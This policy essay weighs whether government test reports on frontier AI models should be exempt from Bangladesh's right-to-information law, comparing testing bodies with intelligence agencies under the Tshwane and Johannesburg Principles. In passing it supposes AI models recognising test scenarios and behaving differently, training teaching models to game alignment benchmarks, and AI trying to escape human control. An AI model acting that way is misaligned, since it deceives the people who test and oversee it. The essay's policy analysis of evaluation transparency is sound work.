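The case for treating AI evaluations as Bangladesh treats its intelligence agencies would go roughly like this:

1. A state may keep information secret to protect national security.
2. Government evaluations of frontier models contain such information.
3. Access laws already deal with such information by excluding certain bodies or whole classes of record.
4. A government may therefore deal with AI evaluations in the same way.

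Even campaigners for openness accept premise 1. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), better known as the Tshwane Principles, lists current defence plans, weapons systems and intelligence sources among the things a state may withhold. The usual objection is that governments abuse this power. The Tshwane Principles note that courts in many countries defer most to the government when it invokes national security, and that excessive secrecy can damage security itself, for instance by stopping agencies and allies from sharing information.

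A defender can reply that abuse of a power is a reason to police it, not to abolish it. That seems right, but the premise then becomes that a state may keep security information secret if someone independent can check that officials have classified it correctly.

Premise 2 is true of only some pages. An answer key on chemical weapons and a working jailbreak are dangerous by any standard, but most of a typical report is not. The defender's best reply is that harmless pieces can combine into something dangerous, which officials call the mosaic effect. A foreign intelligence service with 40 evaluation reports might work out which abilities a government fears most and which it has never tested for. This could happen, but an official who can explain how two tables become dangerous together can withhold one of them, so the mosaic effect doesn't justify withholding the whole report.

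The dangerous pages may also fall outside national security. ARTICLE 19's *Johannesburg Principles on National Security, Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (1996) confine the term to protecting a country's existence, its territory or its capacity to respond to force. Someone who used a chatbot's recipe to release a toxic gas in a railway station could kill many people without threatening any of these. Officials could call the recipe a matter of public safety instead, but under the Tshwane Principles they would still have to meet the same standards where relevant.

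The national security label matters more for deciding who may claim the exemption. Under the Tshwane Principles, only public bodies whose responsibilities include protecting national security may cite it as a reason for secrecy, and a security company needs confirmation from such a body. By that standard, a health ministry that had tested a chatbot couldn't withhold a bad score on national security grounds, and it would be odd to give the chatbot's developer more freedom than a weapons company has.

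Premise 3 is only partly true, even of Bangladesh. The Act excludes eight agencies and exempts foreign secrets as a class, but it applies a harm test to the defence ministry and, on the better reading, to the armed forces. A defender would have to explain why AI evaluators need as much secrecy as the NSI, the civilian intelligence agency, when the army operates with less.

A British case is a small example of the alternative. In the dispute over information on the 2024 general election, the ICO (2025) let the science department redact a report that the department had at first withheld in full. The department could protect its secrets by redacting individual passages, though it did so only after an outsider had started asking questions.

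Redaction is risky because an official may miss a dangerous sentence, and nobody can take back an answer key once it is on the internet. That risk is a good reason to have a second expert read the dangerous chapters before release, but it doesn't justify excluding the testing office from the law, which would also hide its travel budget.

Legislatures excluded intelligence agencies because of how those agencies work. Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if a testing body were also like an intelligence agency in the ways that justify excluding it.

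### Testing bodies and intelligence agencies

An intelligence agency has to hide what it is watching, because a target who finds out will behave differently. An AI testing body examines a company's product, and the company often supplied the model and knows about the test. The model itself is the closest equivalent to an intelligence target, and hiding the wording of the test scenarios addresses the risk that it will recognise the test and behave differently.

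A testing body also has readers outside government, such as hospitals, schools and businesses that have to decide whether to use a model. Most of them can't test it for dangerous abilities themselves. A report that a chatbot's safeguards are weak is more useful once they have read it, unlike an intelligence agency's report on a foreign army, which loses much of its value if the army reads it.

Another reason to publish is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. People can reasonably rely on an inspector's certificate when the method is well established, as with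 testing a car's brakes, but when it isn't, other researchers need to see the evidence to find out whether the method works. Cotra was writing about AI companies and the outside groups that might audit them, but government testers have the same problem.

AI testing is closer to food inspection than to espionage. In their Daily Star column on public-interest overrides, Bari and Naz describe a request for an agriculture department's records on two poultry processors. The information commissioner accepted that the records could damage the companies' reputations and commercial interests. But he noted the department's duties in food safety and disease control, and decided that the interest of people who eat poultry outweighed the possible damage. An office that tests chatbots for hospitals does much the same job. The comparison does not hold for pages of an evaluation that could help someone build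 a weapon, since poultry inspection records are unlikely to do that.

Intelligence agencies and testers also differ in whom they should answer to. People expect an intelligence agency to work for the government of the day, but they have less reason to trust a product test if politicians can influence the result. PBS News reported in November that officials at the American testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement may make the centre look more like an intelligence agency, but it also gives outsiders more reason to ask for the evidence.

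The likeness does hold in some cases. When the National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, the tester is an intelligence agency. Pages that a partner government supplied in confidence raise the same difficulty whether they are about radars or chatbots. An unfixed jailbreak resembles a military plan, which the Tshwane Principles allow a state to withhold for as long as an enemy could use it. But each likeness covers only part of a report or one kind of test, not a whole institution.

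### Testing agreements and foreign agreements

A government that signs a testing agreement with an AI company gets access to something valuable and promises discretion in return, much as it might with a foreign ally. The company, like the ally, can stop cooperating if the government discloses too much.

A government can't make laws for a foreign state, but it can for a company that operates in its territory. If a developer refuses to let anyone test its model, parliament can make testing a condition of sale. This may be slow, and a small country such as Bangladesh has less leverage over a foreign developer than the United States has over an American one. A large AI company may therefore be a little like a foreign state to Bangladesh.

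A company's reasons for wanting secrecy are also mostly commercial, and ordinary exemptions already cover many of them. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision of 8 June, concerned a request for information about the evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications. The regulator ruled that the Home Office could withhold the information under the exemptions for policy still being developed and for information supplied in confidence. The Home Office cited no security exemption. The case did not concern a frontier model's dangerous abilities, but it is evidence that a department can keep an AI evaluation confidential without calling it a security matter. Developers would therefore keep some protection even if the law had no security exemption for AI tests.

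Foreign agreements are a weak model for secrecy. Under the Tshwane Principles, a state should make public the existence and terms of concluded security agreements in all but the most exceptional circumstances. Japan put its defence agreement with Bangladesh online. The principles do let a government withhold information that a foreign state supplies under such an agreement, if it concerns national security and came with an express expectation of confidentiality. The same division would suit a testing agreement, with the terms published and the developer's technical notes kept confidential.

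### The Act against the Johannesburg and Tshwane Principles

The Johannesburg Principles and the Tshwane Principles are the best-known attempts to define when security justifies secrecy. A group of experts that ARTICLE 19 convened in South Africa adopted the first set in October 1995. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* (2013) describes the Johannesburg Principles as "only broad standards", too general to guide detailed reform. The Tshwane Principles followed in June 2013, after 22 organisations and academic centres consulted more than 500 experts from over 70 countries.

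Neither the Johannesburg Principles nor the Tshwane Principles bind any government. Media Defence, which provides legal help to journalists, notes that the Tshwane Principles are not binding international law, but that the free-expression experts of the United Nations and three regional organisations welcomed them. A government could fairly object that campaigners for openness did much of the drafting. Murad and Hoque name the Johannesburg Principles in their title, but the nine principles they apply to Bangladesh come from a later set, which ARTICLE 19 published in 1999. Their article therefore doesn't establish how well the Act meets the Johannesburg or Tshwane standards.

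| Standard | Johannesburg (1995) | Tshwane (2013) | Section 7 | Section 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow grounds | Specific, narrow categories | Narrow categories, and no body exempt | Partly | No |
| Shown harm | Serious threat | Real and identifiable risk of significant harm | Weak or absent | No |
| Time limits | None stated | No indefinite secrecy | No | No |
| Independent review | By an authority that can see the record, and by courts | The same, and it must be quick and cheap | By the Commission, but the Act bars court appeals | Only for corruption and human-rights violations |
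| Public-interest test | A primary consideration | Harm must outweigh the public interest | No | Only for corruption and human-rights violations |

Section 32 clearly breaks the Tshwane rule that no public authority may be exempt from disclosure, which expressly covers intelligence agencies. But India and Britain break it too, so Bangladesh is hardly unusual in this respect.

The grounds in section 7 are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the Act for AI. A government that borrowed the section for AI evaluations would rely most on clause (o), which fits them best but is one of the section's weakest parts. RTI Rating deducted a point for this clause because international standards do not recognise keeping research secret for "strategic" reasons as an exception.

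The Act requires much less evidence of harm than the Tshwane Principles do. Suppose officials refuse to say what share of harmful requests a chatbot turned down. Under clause (a), they could argue that criminals "may" choose the chatbot with the worst score, and a lenient reviewer might accept that. Under the principles, they would have to give specific reasons for expecting significant harm, and they would struggle, because criminals can try several chatbots themselves in an afternoon. The principles also accept confidentiality between states as a ground for secrecy, but unlike clause (c), they require the government to show a risk and weigh it against the public interest.

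The Johannesburg Principles set no time limit on secrecy. Under the Tshwane Principles, the official who classifies a record should name the date or event that will end its secrecy, and no record may stay classified indefinitely. Extending the period beyond the legal maximum requires exceptional circumstances and a new decision by a different person. The RTI Rating gave Bangladesh zero out of two points for time limits because no clause in the Act ends an exemption once a record reaches a certain age.

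The Tshwane Principles suggest a review at least every five years, which is much too slow for AI, since a model may be obsolete within one or two. It works better to tie secrecy to an event, such as when a weakness is repaired or a test question is retired. The principles would allow a chemical-weapons answer key to be kept secret for decades, but someone would have to justify this again at each review.

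Independent review is the part of the Act most worth copying. RTI Rating gave full marks for the Commission's power to read secret records and issue binding decisions, but none for access to the courts, because of section 29. It also gave full marks for the commissioners' job security, since section 16 normally lets the government remove them only by the process for removing a Supreme Court judge. Yet the interim government removed the chief commissioner and left the post empty, as *Nahreen Islam first woman to head Information Commission Bangladesh* reported. The rating doesn't reflect this because it scores the text of the law. A country that copied the Commission would need a rule for vacancies, such as sending complaints to a judge whenever there are no commissioners.

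The Act also lacks a ban on appointing people with strong political connections, which cost it another point.

The lack of a public-interest test would matter a great deal for AI. Under the Tshwane Principles, the public should normally get any information that could help people understand an actual or imminent threat to public health or safety, or protect themselves from it, including when a private company is the cause. If hospitals were using a chatbot with an unfixed weakness, that could include the existence of the weakness and advice on limiting the damage.

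Bari and Naz acknowledge that the public interest is hard to define, that access laws deliberately leave it undefined, and that applying a public interest test takes mature judgement and expertise in each case. Bangladesh's understaffed Commission would struggle to do this for AI evaluations, at least without technical advisers.

Bangladesh does better than the United States in one respect, because anyone can read the rules its officials apply. Under the Tshwane Principles, the public should be able to read the rules for classifying information and comment on them before they take effect. The White House has kept its whole framework for testing frontier models private, so outsiders can't tell what it requires officials to keep secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected in August that this puts the testing regime in a black box and is contrary to the rule of law.

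### Other ways to decide who sees an evaluation

The simplest alternative to publishing a whole report or exempting the body that wrote it from disclosure is to publish a summary. Senator Ted Budd has asked the American centre to publish what it can, and Canada's guidance for AI testers recommends describing a dangerous dataset without releasing it. A hospital would quickly learn from a summary whether a model was safe enough to use. But the people who write the summary choose what to leave out, and they may stop writing summaries if no law requires them to.

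The ordinance of February 2026, which has since lapsed, briefly required every authority in Bangladesh to publish information about its decisions, audit reports and spending, and to explain its major policies, according to BSS. Under it, a ministry that decided to let hospitals use a chatbot might have had to publish its reasons, though perhaps not the test results.

Vetted researchers could check what a summary leaves out. A proposal published by FAS, an American science-policy group, would have the Department of Defense designate qualified federally funded research centres to assess the standards for evaluating frontier models. These centres are independent organisations that work mainly for the government, and many already handle classified material. According to the proposal, the June executive order lets one authority both set and verify the standards, with nobody outside to catch its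 errors, and has no established criteria for choosing a "trusted partner".

Research centres of this kind would probably be more independent of AI companies than of the government that pays them. Vetting also doesn't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises this problem about the outside evaluators that leading AI companies have agreed to admit. A reviewer who spends a week in a secure room but can't rerun the test, or can't publish a disagreement, adds little that the public can rely on. And if the methods are as unsettled as Cotra thinks, a few approved experts could all make the same mistake.

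Confidential reports to legislators are an older idea that comes from the oversight of intelligence agencies. The US Congress has had committees for this since the 1970s, and under the Tshwane Principles oversight bodies should see whatever they need for their work, however secret. Legislators can summon officials, cut budgets and change the law, none of which a vetted scientist can do. Without a right to the reports, a legislator has to write to a minister and hope for an answer, as Representative Ro Khanna did in August over the unpublished results on Chinese models.

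The drawback is that legislators can't tell voters what they have read. Few of them could spot a badly designed test, and a governing party's members may not want to embarrass their own ministers. The arrangement also depends on there being a parliament. Bangladesh had none from August 2024 until the election of February 2026, so no legislator could have read a secret report during that time.

The last alternative is to release everything after a fixed time. The Tshwane Principles propose a legal maximum on how long any security secret can be kept, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose withholding general accounts of jailbreaks for a set period. A fixed date is easy to enforce because nobody has to argue about harm. But a single date can't suit a whole evaluation. Twelve months would be too long to withhold results from a hospital that is choosing a chatbot now, and far too short to withhold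 a recipe for a toxic gas.

Separate release dates for each kind of information would work better. Scores could come out when the model goes on sale, and the existence of a weakness could be disclosed within 90 days. An independent expert could review the answer key every few years. Officials would have to fix these dates before they saw the results, since otherwise they could delay the most embarrassing findings the longest.
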